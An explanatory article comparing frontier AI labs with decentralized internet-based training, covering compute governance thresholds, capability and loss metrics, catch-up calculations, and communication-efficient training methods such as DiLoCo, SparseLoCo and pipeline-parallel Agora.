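# Is the Lead of Frontier AI Labs over Decentralized AI Widening?

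## Frontier labs, open-weight developers and decentralized networks

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the strongest AI models in data centers that they own or rent. A much smaller set of projects trains models over the ordinary internet, on computers that belong to many different people. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that the largest models from these projects had taken about a thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4, then a leading model from xAI. Whether the companies' lead is growing or shrinking is disputed. The answer affects who will control strong AI and whether governments can monitor its development.

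### Control and oversight

If only the owners of giant data centers can build strong AI, those owners, and the governments with power over them, decide who may use it and on what terms. Jake Brukhman argued in Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) that a data center, unlike a network of millions of machines, can be "outspent, sanctioned, or seized". Brukhman has a financial interest in the claim because he founded CoinFund, which invests in decentralized AI companies. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) count cheap, collectively owned models as a possible guard against concentrated power, but take no position on whether decentralization is good overall. *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, an October 2026 study by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen for the Decentralization Research Center, found that frontier-scale training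 remains concentrated but that the alternatives now being built do not depend on matching the frontier, which makes the concentration somewhat less important.

The question also matters for oversight, because governments can count chips and see data centers before there is a model to test. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), which presents one method of training on scattered machines, gives the usual reasons why computing power is convenient to regulate: authorities can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and its supply chain runs through few firms. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, notes that the largest data centers use so much electricity and land that grid monitoring and satellite images reveal them. Some laws therefore set thresholds based on the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI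 Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, sometimes before training is complete, according to the law firm Freshfields. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

Epoch AI points out that many proposals of this kind work only as long as training over the internet stays far behind. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption that frontier training happens in identifiable data centers "increasingly fragile". Rahman concludes that distributed training weakens the rules, though chip registries, inspections and whistleblower programs together could restore much of the oversight. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, were less worried in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy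 nightmare — yet*. They said only about a dozen companies own enough data centers to train a frontier model, so there are few companies to watch, however many sites each one uses. That argument holds for companies but would fail for a network of thousands of small owners, if one could get near the frontier.

A widening lead keeps oversight workable but leaves power with a few firms, and a narrowing lead has the opposite effects. Fixed thresholds complicate this, because a network could cross 10²⁵ operations while falling further behind the labs. The labs can also stay below a threshold meant for them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

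### How a model learns

A language model is a very large formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage, the model goes through a very large body of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position.

Loss measures how badly a language model predicts the next token. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss at that position is −ln p, and the model's loss is the average over all positions. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of one half gives about 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, or 4 and 2 in these two examples, which is why researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity".

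Training lowers a model's loss in steps. In each step, the computers take a new batch of text and calculate the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each parameter would change the loss. They then update every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million. Epoch AI calculates that this took about 235,000 updates. When many chips share the work in the standard way, they must combine their gradients at every update. This is the main reason companies put their chips close together and connect them with very fast links.

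In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the many methods in modern AI besides pretraining as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus.

Post-training is everything that follows pretraining. Developers usually fine-tune the pretrained model on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts, and a program or another model scores them. The model's parameters are then updated to make the better attempts more likely. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that post-training teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things, and that pretraining loss does not capture this stage. Its effect can be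 large. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from RL.

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For pretraining, a short rule gives a good estimate:

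C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the computation in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating the gradient takes about four more. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens over the internet, with contributors on several continents. The rule gives 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP, about 1/170 of the European threshold.

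Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these models N should count only the parameters used. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. With N set to 37 billion, the rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure DeepSeek reported. Counting all the parameters would make the estimate about 18 times as high.

### Who owns the computers, and who gets the weights

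A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable current models in data centers it owns or rents. An open-weight developer publishes its models' trained parameters for anyone to download. A decentralized network is a group of independently owned computers, connected over the public internet, that trains or runs one model together. Each participant's machine, or cluster of machines, is a node. Some networks are permissionless, meaning anyone can join without approval, while others admit only vetted contributors.

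These definitions rest on two separate facts about a model: who owned the computers that trained it, and whether the developer released the weights. A company can release the weights of a model it trained entirely on its own machines, and a network that pools computers does not have to release its weights. People often confuse the two facts because decentralized projects have so far tended to release their models, and because "open" and "decentralized" sound like the same cause.

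Releasing a model's weights lets others run it and train it further, but rebuilding it from scratch also requires information about its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

Writers also use different terms for training across multiple sites. Kryś and colleagues propose "distributed training" for a run that one central entity coordinates across several distant sites, and "decentralised training" for a run on computers that a community contributes, with no central coordinator. They sort examples by the number of parties and locations. Grok 3 was trained by one party in one location, GPT-4.5 by one party (OpenAI) across many locations, and INTELLECT-1 by many parties across many locations. They put a question mark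 in the remaining category, where many parties would put their computers in one place. Other writers use the terms more loosely, and Epoch AI applies "decentralized" even to training across one company's linked data centers.

The condition that there be no coordinator is hard to meet. A training run can depend on a single server to merge everyone's updates, or on an organization that assigns the work and monitors the machines. When Kryś and colleagues wrote, no training protocol had completely eliminated central control, so no run would have met their definition if it were applied strictly. Ownership of the machines is a more usable test. INTELLECT-1 belongs with the decentralized networks because independent parties supplied the machines, even though one start-up organized the run.

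### Three hard cases

DeepSeek-V3 is an open-weight model that anyone can download, but it was trained on one company's cluster. Its strength is therefore not evidence that pooled home computers can rival a data center. A decentralized network can still download a model of this kind and train it further. Prime Intellect did this with INTELLECT-2, for which more than 800 nodes contributed to reinforcement learning on QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model. In such cases, the network deserves credit for what its own training added, and the developer of the original model for the rest.

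When a frontier lab trains a model across its own distant data centers, the computing is geographically spread out but still under one company's control. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data center buildings, and Microsoft is planning a network of large sites that can train together. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a much larger network, owned by one company, that would use 10 gigawatts for a training run across 23 sites connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable. The sites would be spread out because few places can supply that much electricity to one customer. Each link would carry 6 petabits per second, a hundred million times the 60 megabits of a typical home upload connection. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. This fits Kryś and colleagues'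 definition of distributed training, which they expect to reinforce the leading companies' dominance by freeing them from local limits on electricity supply.

The third case is a decentralized-AI company that trains centrally. After its internet runs, Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-3, a larger fine-tuning and RL project that Epoch AI notes was done in a centralized setting. INTELLECT-3 therefore counts as an open-weight model rather than a decentralized one. Epoch AI thinks its success could lead to larger decentralized RL runs, but that is a forecast, not evidence of what networks have already done. The classification has to go by training run rather than by company, because the same company can fall into different groups from one year to the next.

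### The argument that the lead is widening

The case for a growing lead over decentralized networks has five premises, and each has met with a serious reply.

1. **Frontier labs have far more money, and money buys computing power.** Anthropic's stock-market filing showed $134 billion in cash, according to Latent Space's *Anthropic files for $2T IPO in 2 weeks*, while Kryś and colleagues put the total venture funding of the most prominent decentralized start-ups at about $145 million in 2025. The reply is that decentralized runs started tiny and have grown about 20-fold a year in computation, against 5-fold for frontier training, by Epoch AI's estimate.

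2. **The labs can hire better staff.** But good ideas get out: INTELLECT-1 relied on DiLoCo, a training method that Google DeepMind researchers had published.

3. **Post-training rewards both money and skill,** since rollouts use up computing power and good tasks and scoring take expertise to design. Yet RL also suits slow connections, Kryś and colleagues argue, because scattered machines can generate rollouts separately and send back only the results.

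4. **Pretraining at the labs is speeding up.** OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, calculate Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. A pseudonymous commentator, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suspects a one-time catch-up after two years in which OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining.

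5. **AI now speeds up AI research, and the labs get the strongest models first.** Anthropic alone had three unreleased models from August to November 2026, 机器之心 reported. Outsiders do not wait long for similar tools, however, if Mozilla is right that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months.

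## What it means for a lead to widen

Epoch AI's figure of 20-fold yearly growth for decentralized runs concerns computation, while Mozilla's four months for open-weight models concerns time. A lead can shrink on one of these measures and grow on the other, even when everyone agrees on the facts. Writers on the subject use five yardsticks:

- The compute ratio is the number of operations in the frontier's largest training run, divided by the number in the follower's.
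- The lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it.
- The ECI difference is the gap in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models).
- The loss difference is how much worse the follower's model predicts unseen text.
- The task difference is what the frontier model can do and the follower's cannot, such as finishing a longer piece of work.

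### The compute ratio and the time to catch up

Suppose the frontier's largest run uses R times as much computation as the largest decentralized run. Frontier runs grow by a factor g_f each year, and decentralized runs by a factor g_d. After t years the ratio is

R × (g_f / g_d)^t

The network catches up when this equals 1. Solving for t gives

t = ln(R) / ln(g_d / g_f)

In December 2025 Epoch AI put R at about 1,000, g_d at 20 and g_f at 5. These values give a catch-up time of 6.91 / 1.39, or 5.0 years. Epoch AI's article gives five and a half years, which implies a starting gap of about 2,000 (4 to the power 5.5), because the gap shrinks by a factor of 4 each year at these growth rates. Rounding may explain the mismatch, since decentralized growth of 17.6-fold instead of 20-fold would also give five and a half years with R at exactly 1,000. R also depends on which decentralized run one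 picks, because the largest pretraining runs ranged from 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Starting from the bottom of that range, R is nearer 10,000 and catching up takes 6.6 years.

The catch-up time depends far more on the growth rates than on R. Doubling R adds only half a year, as does needing twice the computation to get an equally good model. But if decentralized runs grow 10-fold a year instead of 20-fold, the catch-up time doubles to about 10 years. At 5-fold growth the denominator is zero, so the network never catches up, and below that the ratio rises. Whether 20-fold growth has continued since December 2025 therefore matters more than the exact size of the gap.

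The formula also assumes that both growth rates hold until decentralized runs catch up. To do so in five years, those runs would have to become 3.2 million times as large. Epoch AI looked at the largest volunteer computing project and at the Bitcoin network, and judged that runs 50 to 5,000 times as large as those of 2025 were possible. At 20-fold annual growth, decentralized runs would reach even the upper limit in under three years. The labs would then still be using about 19 times as much computation, and the ratio would start rising again if the networks stopped growing and the labs did not. Epoch AI did not expect decentralized runs to catch up in scale this decade.

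### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Computation is only an input, and comparing the trained models requires a common test. A single benchmark is useful only briefly, because weak models all score near zero on it and, a year or two later, strong models all score near 100%. The index therefore links many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*). If models A and B have both taken an easy test, and B and C have both taken a hard one, B's results make it possible to compare A with C. The statistical method, item response theory, comes from education, where it is used to compare students who sat different exams.

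Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The benchmark's slope sets how sharply scores change around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model with a capability of 140 should score 39% and a model with a capability of 150 should score 59%. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, the same two models should score 25% and 72%.

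Epoch AI first rescales the raw results so that random guessing earns zero, and corrects for known faulty questions, as its *Included benchmarks* explains. A program then estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of scores, without using release dates, companies or computation. The scores determine only the models' relative positions, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with degrees Celsius, differences on this scale are meaningful but ratios are not, so a model at 150 is not one and a half times as capable as a model at 100.

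Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* gives some idea of what a difference in points means. GPT-4, at about 126, solved 92% of a set of grade-school math problems and 1% of a mock competition exam for strong high-school students. GPT-5, 24 points higher, solved 87% of the mock exam and a quarter of FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 scores 100 in Epoch AI's September 2026 data (90% interval: 90 to 106), and models near 100 solve about a fifth of the grade-school problems. When INTELLECT-1 came out in November 2024, the best public model, OpenAI's o1-mini, was 36 points above it. Meta's LLaMA-13B had reached INTELLECT-1's level 21 months earlier and was itself well short of the frontier.

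Points also correspond roughly to the length of the tasks a model can finish. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched in 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, found that its capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

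The index has several weaknesses as a measure of a lead. A single number cannot show that a model is stronger at some tasks than others. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their general score predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. The equal spacing of the points depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, and a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale relative to others. A benchmark also measures ability less precisely as models come close to solving it. In a toy calculation, *A benchmark is a sensor* places a model that scores 50% on the hardest FrontierMath problems at 161.6, give or take 0.75, and a model that scores 95% at 176, give or take 4. Finally, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, so the index leaves out decentralized models that nobody has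 tested widely.

### Months and points

A lag in months and a gap in points are linked by the speed of the frontier:

gap in points = points gained per year × lag in years

If the frontier gains 7 points a year, a follower that always stays four months behind trails by 2.3 points. If the frontier speeds up to 14 points a year, the gap grows to 4.7 points, though the follower is still four months behind. The gap grows during the first four months after the frontier speeds up, while the follower is still repeating the frontier's earlier, slower progress.

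Epoch AI estimates that the frontier gained 6 points a year with conventional models and has gained 14 a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At those rates, a lag that stayed at four months would grow from 2 points to 4.7.

Conversely, if a follower stays 4 points behind as the frontier speeds up, its lag falls from eight months at the old speed to about three and a half at the new one, even though it is no closer to the frontier in capability. Months are the better unit for someone deciding whether to wait for a cheaper model. Points are better for a company that has to compete against today's best model, or a security team that has to defend a network against it.

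Index points can also be related to training compute. Ho and colleagues model capability as k × ln(F) + b, where F is training compute and b represents the quality of the algorithms. If two developers use equally good algorithms, the gap between them is k × ln(R), where R is the ratio of their training compute, so a constant ratio means a constant gap. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, with an average of 0.168 and a range of 0.12 to 0.20. One unit on their original scale is about 24 points on today's index, judging by the two models that anchor it. A 1,000-fold compute ratio therefore corresponds to a gap of about 28 points, or 20 to 33 across the range of k, and a tenfold ratio to about 9.

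The central estimate is that better algorithms alone add about 7 points a year at fixed computation, with a wide uncertainty range of roughly 2 to 12. A network whose training methods are a year out of date would therefore lose nearly as many points as one with a tenth of the computation.

### Why the gap in loss can shrink

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, reach a more hopeful conclusion for small developers. By "meek" models they mean models trained or run on a limited budget, and they argue that these will approach the best models even if the largest companies keep scaling up much faster. Their argument starts from an empirical law for how loss falls with training computation C:

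L = E + A × C^(−α)

E is the loss that remains no matter how much computation is used, because text is partly unpredictable. A and α set how far above E the loss starts and how fast it falls toward E. The paper uses E = 1.7, A = 1,070 and α = 0.155.

Now let the follower train with computation C and the frontier lab with R × C. Subtracting one loss from the other removes E and leaves

gap = A × C^(−α) × (1 − R^(−α))

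If R stays constant, so does the expression in brackets, while the rest of the formula falls as C grows. With α rounded to 0.15 and both sides growing 5-fold a year, the gap shrinks by about 21% a year (5^(−0.15) ≈ 0.79) and halves in under three years, even though the lab keeps its full advantage in computation. This is because of diminishing returns. Both models are approaching the same floor, and the leading model has less room left to improve.

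With the paper's constants, a decentralized run of 6 × 10²³ FLOP would reach a loss of 1.92, and a frontier run 1,000 times as large would reach 1.78.

The case that Gundlach and colleagues study is harsher on the follower. Their small developer has $1,000 to spend on training, and that sum never grows. Hardware gets 1.4 times better each year and algorithms 2.8 times better, for everyone, so the small developer's effective computation still grows 3.9-fold a year. The frontier company also increases its spending 3.57-fold a year, which brings its growth to 14-fold. The compute ratio therefore rises every year without limit. Starting from equal budgets, the loss gap first widens, then peaks, then shrinks. The peak comes after

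t = ln[ln(g_h × g_a × g_i) / ln(g_h × g_a)] / (α × ln(g_i))

years, where g_h, g_a and g_i are the yearly growth factors for hardware, algorithms and investment. With the figures above, that is 3.3 years. The company is then using about 70 times as much computation and its advantage in loss is 0.20. After ten years it uses roughly 340,000 times as much, and the advantage has fallen to 0.09. The timing is sensitive to α, however. With an older estimate of 0.057, the paper puts the peak at about ten years.

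A decentralized network whose runs keep growing is in a better position than this small developer. But the result is about loss, and two of its premises need scrutiny.

### Unequal algorithms and data

The derivation gives both sides the same E, A and α. If the labs have secret methods that make each operation count for more by a fixed multiple, the effect is the same as a larger R. The gap starts out bigger but still shrinks at the same rate. If the labs keep finding improvements that never spread, the follower's progress slows. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, argues that the two sides still converge in the long run, provided that shared progress does not stop altogether. But if the labs' better training data gives them a lower floor E, the gap settles at the difference between the two floors and never closes.

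The law also does not cover everything developers do. Gundlach and colleagues explain convergence by saying that all models approach the same fixed body of human text, and they are unsure what happens when models learn from their own attempts or from synthetic data. That is a large exception now that reinforcement learning is a standard part of training. GPT-4o and o3, the pair Lorica compared, are far apart on the index despite their similar pretraining loss. OpenAI's recent acceleration in loss is also hard to explain with one curve whose constants never change.

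The paper's own data were mixed. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens were quickly catching up with the best. But when the authors grouped open models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training computation, the gap looked constant or growing, and they called the evidence inconclusive.

### What a small difference in loss is worth

The other premise is that a small difference in loss means a small difference in what models can do. Gundlach and colleagues themselves doubt that this holds in every case. For example, few tokens in a large body of text involve arithmetic, so a model that has learned the rules of arithmetic may have only a slightly lower average loss than one that has not.

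Long tasks give a more general reason for doubt. Suppose a task has n steps, a model fails at each step with probability ε, and one failure ruins the task. The longest task it completes with probability q is then

n ≈ −ln(q) / ε

A model with a 2% error rate per step has an even chance of completing a task of about 34 steps, and a model with a 1% error rate has an even chance at about 69. If both models halve their error rates, the difference in error rate shrinks from 1 percentage point to half a point, but the gap in task length doubles because they can now manage about 69 and 138 steps.

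Fogelson and colleagues generalize this to developers whose computation grows at different exponential rates. The gap eventually goes to zero on any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of correct answers. If the measure has no ceiling, the gap goes to zero only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation (given fairly regular growth). Capability on Ho and colleagues' scale grows with the logarithm of computation, which is too fast for the gap to close. So the small developer with the $1,000 budget falls about 5 points further behind on the index every year, even though its loss gets closer to the frontier's.

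They illustrate the split with METR's data, using a follower that moves along the frontier's path at 55% of its speed. By their formula, the gap in success rates on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points around late 2026 and falls below 3 points by 2034, while the gap in time horizon keeps growing. These are stylized estimates rather than forecasts, but they show that the gap in success rates can widen for years even if it eventually closes.

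We can compare the five yardsticks in one imaginary case. Suppose both sides' runs grow 5-fold a year, the ratio between them stays at 1,000, algorithms don't change, and the frontier model starts with a time horizon of 8 hours. The estimates above then give the following:

| Yardstick | At the start | Three years later | The lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ratio | 1,000 | 1,000 | Unchanged |
| Lag | 4.3 years | 4.3 years | Unchanged |
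| ECI difference | 28 points | 28 points | Unchanged |
| Loss difference | 0.145 | 0.069 | Narrower |
| Time horizon, frontier and follower | 8 hours and 10 minutes | about 115 hours and 2.5 hours | Wider by about 106 hours |

Even in the last row, whether the lead widens depends on how it is measured. The frontier model's horizon is about 46 times the follower's at both dates, so the lead is wider as a difference but unchanged as a ratio.

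The right measure depends on what the capability is for. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess, where engines keep improving but any cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion. For someone who only wants to beat humans, the gap has closed. Some dangerous abilities may be similar. If a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, most of the harm is already possible, and a stronger model elsewhere changes little. By contrast, when a contract goes to whichever model performs best, even the smallest lead wins all of it. Further improvement also seems to stay useful in research and long software projects, since there is always a longer or harder task to attempt. For those, a shrinking difference in loss is weak evidence that followers are catching up.

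### Models that outsiders cannot test

Public measurements of capability rely on models that outsiders can use, or at least on published scores. Epoch AI dates the frontier by public release, but labs have each model before releasing it and may never release some. Anthropic, for example, had three unreleased models between August and November 2026. Other models are only partly visible. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a score for cybersecurity but none on the general scale.

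If a lab holds a model back for h_f months and a follower holds its own back for h_d months, then

true lag = public lag + h_f − h_d

Decentralized projects have tended to publish what they train, so h_d is usually small, which makes the public lag a lower bound on the true lag. Suppose a lab keeps a model for three months before release and a network publishes at once. A public lag of four months then means a true lag of seven, and at 14 points a year the three hidden months add another 3.5 points to the gap. The compute ratio and the loss difference also understate the lead when a lab keeps its largest run or its best loss to itself. The bound can fail if nobody has tested a network's best model.

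The true lag matters for a lab's own research because its staff can use a model before its release. Ordinary users cannot, so the public lag may be the one that matters to them. If labs held models for four months before release instead of one, the true lag would grow by three months while the public lag stayed the same.

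## How a model is trained over the internet, and what is lost

The compute ratio counts an operation in a decentralized network as equal to one in a data center. The decentralized operation usually contributes less to training, because machines on the internet must either wait for one another or train with incomplete information about what the others have learned.

In the standard method, data parallelism, every node holds a full copy of the model, processes its own share of each batch, and exchanges gradients with the other nodes before each update. Epoch AI worked out what this would mean for DeepSeek-V3 at 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed. The gradient has 671 billion entries of 32 bits each, and a node must send one and receive one:

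2 × 671 × 10⁹ × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10⁶ bits per second) ≈ 716,000 seconds

*Decentralized Training Looms* (Long 2024) puts the links inside a data center at about 500 gigabits per second, compared with 200 megabits per second over the internet. Over the internet, one update would take about 8 days, and the run's 235,000 updates would take about 5,000 years. To keep each exchange under ten minutes, the model could have no more than about 600 million parameters.

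### Exchanging updates less often

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), the 2023 method behind INTELLECT-1, lets nodes train alone for a while before they compare results. One round works as follows:

1. All M nodes start from the same parameters, θ.
2. Each node takes H ordinary training steps on its own data, called inner steps. Node m ends up with its own parameters, θ_m.
3. Each node calculates its pseudo-gradient, the total change it has made: Δ_m = θ − θ_m.
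4. The nodes average their pseudo-gradients to get Δ.
5. They use Δ to update the shared parameters θ. This is the outer step, and the next round starts from the result.

The pseudo-gradient is the old parameters minus the new ones because a gradient points in the direction that makes the loss worse, and an optimizer subtracts it. The outer step also uses momentum, a running total of past updates that keeps the model moving in directions on which successive rounds agree:

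v ← μv + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv)

Here v is the running total, μ (typically 0.9) sets how slowly old updates fade from it, and η is the size of the outer step. With μ = 0 and η = 1, the new θ would be the average of the nodes' parameters. In the original DiLoCo experiments, momentum gave much better models than this plain averaging.

Because the nodes communicate only once every H steps, their total traffic falls by a factor of H. Epoch AI notes that the original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small drop in performance. Performance drops because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them does not produce the same model as joint training would.

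In DiLoCo, each node still sends the whole model at once, so peak traffic does not fall, and training stops until the exchange finishes. In the INTELLECT-1 run, nodes trained for about 38 minutes between synchronizations, each of which took about 8 minutes. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a method that removes most of the wait. It divides the parameters into fragments, exchanges them at staggered times, and lets nodes keep training while a fragment is in transit. It also shortens each number sent to 4 bits. Epoch AI estimates the combined saving at about 100-fold.

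Infrequent exchange alone does not reduce bandwidth needs enough for home connections. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulated how much bandwidth a model of DeepSeek-V3's size would need for its chips to spend half their time computing. Ordinary data parallelism needed 324 gigabits per second, while DiLoCo with 300 inner steps needed 1.7, still 28 times the home upload speed.

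### Sending fewer bits

SparseLoCo keeps DiLoCo's rounds and compresses what the nodes send. The start-up Covenant AI used it to train a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens in a run that anyone with suitable hardware could join. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, give the update for node r as:

Δ_r = θ − θ_r

Δ̂_r = Q(Top-k(βe_r + Δ_r))

e_r ← βe_r + Δ_r − Δ̂_r

θ ← θ − α × (average of Δ̂_r over all nodes)

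The first line is the DiLoCo pseudo-gradient. The node then multiplies e_r, its store of unsent changes, by β (0.95 in this run) and adds the result to the pseudo-gradient. Top-k keeps only the k entries with the largest absolute values, and Q rounds each of them to one of four levels, which takes 2 bits. The node sends the result, Δ̂_r. In the third line, everything it left out or rounded away goes back into the store. The last line applies the average of all the compressed updates with step size α, which was 1 for most of the run.

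Such drastic selection can work because of the store, which is called error feedback. Suppose one parameter's change, Δ, is always a tenth of the size needed to be sent. Without the store, the node would never send it. The store adds up the unsent changes, which fade by 5% each round, so after 14 rounds the total is Δ × (1 − 0.95¹⁴) / (1 − 0.95), or about ten times Δ, and the node can send it. The fading does lose some information, because a change left unsent for 14 rounds shrinks by about half.

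The compression ratio follows from the settings. SparseLoCo divides the parameters into chunks of 4,096 and keeps 64 entries from each. An entry needs 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, since 2¹² is 4,096:

uncompressed chunk: 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits

compressed chunk: 64 × (12 + 2) = 896 bits

ratio: 131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146

Most of the remaining traffic is positions. A perfect code would need only about 7.4 bits per position, but Lidin and colleagues found that codes close to this limit took too much computation. The ratio also assumes a baseline of 32-bit numbers, and would be 73 against 16-bit numbers.

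Covenant's nodes took 30 inner steps per round, so compared with sending a full update at every step, they reduced the data sent by a factor of 146 × 30, or about 4,400. The same reduction would cut the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example to about 14 months.

The saving is smaller for downloads than for uploads. Different nodes select different positions, so combining their updates produces a larger message, and each node has to download everyone else's update. For the 72-billion-parameter model, a compressed update is about 2 gigabytes instead of 288. With 20 nodes, each uploads 2 gigabytes per round and downloads 37, which makes the download saving about 230-fold. With ten times as many nodes, each would download about ten times as much, unless someone combined the updates first.

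Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of training, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. They say each node could upload at no more than 110 megabits per second and download at no more than 500, which looks too slow for these volumes of data. At those speeds, the upload alone would take over two minutes and the downloads ten. The reported time would roughly fit if the limits applied to each of a node's eight GPUs, but each node would then have a connection of several gigabits per second, far faster than most homes have.

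### Splitting the model across machines

With DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, every node has to hold the entire model, so Covenant expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 data center chips. Pipeline parallelism removes this requirement by giving each machine only a few of the model's layers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from the start-up Pluralis Research. It was used to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, over 40 days, mostly on consumer graphics cards.

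Agora divides the model's 32 layers into seven consecutive stages, and each stage has copies on several machines. A coordinating program, which needs no GPU, sends a piece of text to a machine in the first stage, receives the result, passes it to a machine in the second, and so on until a machine in the last stage calculates the loss. The gradients then travel back through the same machines.

Over the network, stages send each other activations, the intermediate numbers that one layer passes to the next. Pluralis-8B has 5,120 of them per token and handles 4,096 tokens at a time. At 32 bits each, that makes 671 megabits, which would take over three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. A middle stage needs only about 0.3 seconds to do its calculations.

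Agora shrinks the activations about 100-fold by changing the model's design. In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum X. Agora forces every layer to write that output in the form

W = ZUᵀ

where W is the layer's output matrix, Z is a matrix that the model learns, and U is a fixed matrix, shared by all stages, with 5,120 rows but only about 51 columns. Everything the layers add to the sum then lies in the same 51-dimensional subspace. After subtracting the parts that the next machine can work out for itself, a machine sends XU, which has about 51 numbers per token. The next machine multiplies by Uᵀ and recovers the activations exactly.

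The compression is lossless, but it restricts what the model can learn. Pluralis-8B has the layout of a 12-billion-parameter model but only 8.6 billion trainable parameters. Avraham and colleagues report that the restriction did not harm training in their smaller tests.

Machines that hold copies of the same stage also have to stay in agreement. Every 20 steps, they average 5% of their parameters, a different 5% each time, so that every parameter has its turn once in 400 steps. This needs a four-hundredth of the traffic of averaging everything at every step. The exchange runs in the background, and by the time the average comes back, a machine's parameters have already moved on. It therefore adds only the correction:

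θ ← θ + (average − snapshot)

The snapshot is the set of parameter values that the machine sent at the start of the exchange. If the machine replaced its current values with the average, it would erase whatever it had learned since then. Parameters can still be averaged after this delay because they change slowly, whereas a gradient is useful only for the step that produced it.

Larger models make pipeline parallelism easier. If each token has d activations, the traffic between stages grows in proportion to d. A layer mostly multiplies by matrices with d rows and columns, so its computation grows with d². Doubling d therefore doubles the data to send but quadruples the computing time during which it can be sent, which halves the bandwidth a machine needs. Researchers call this the square-cube law, because if the number of tokens handled together also grows with d, traffic grows with the square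 of d and computation with the cube. This helps only partly, because a very large model needs more stages to fit into small machines, and each extra stage adds another trip across the internet.

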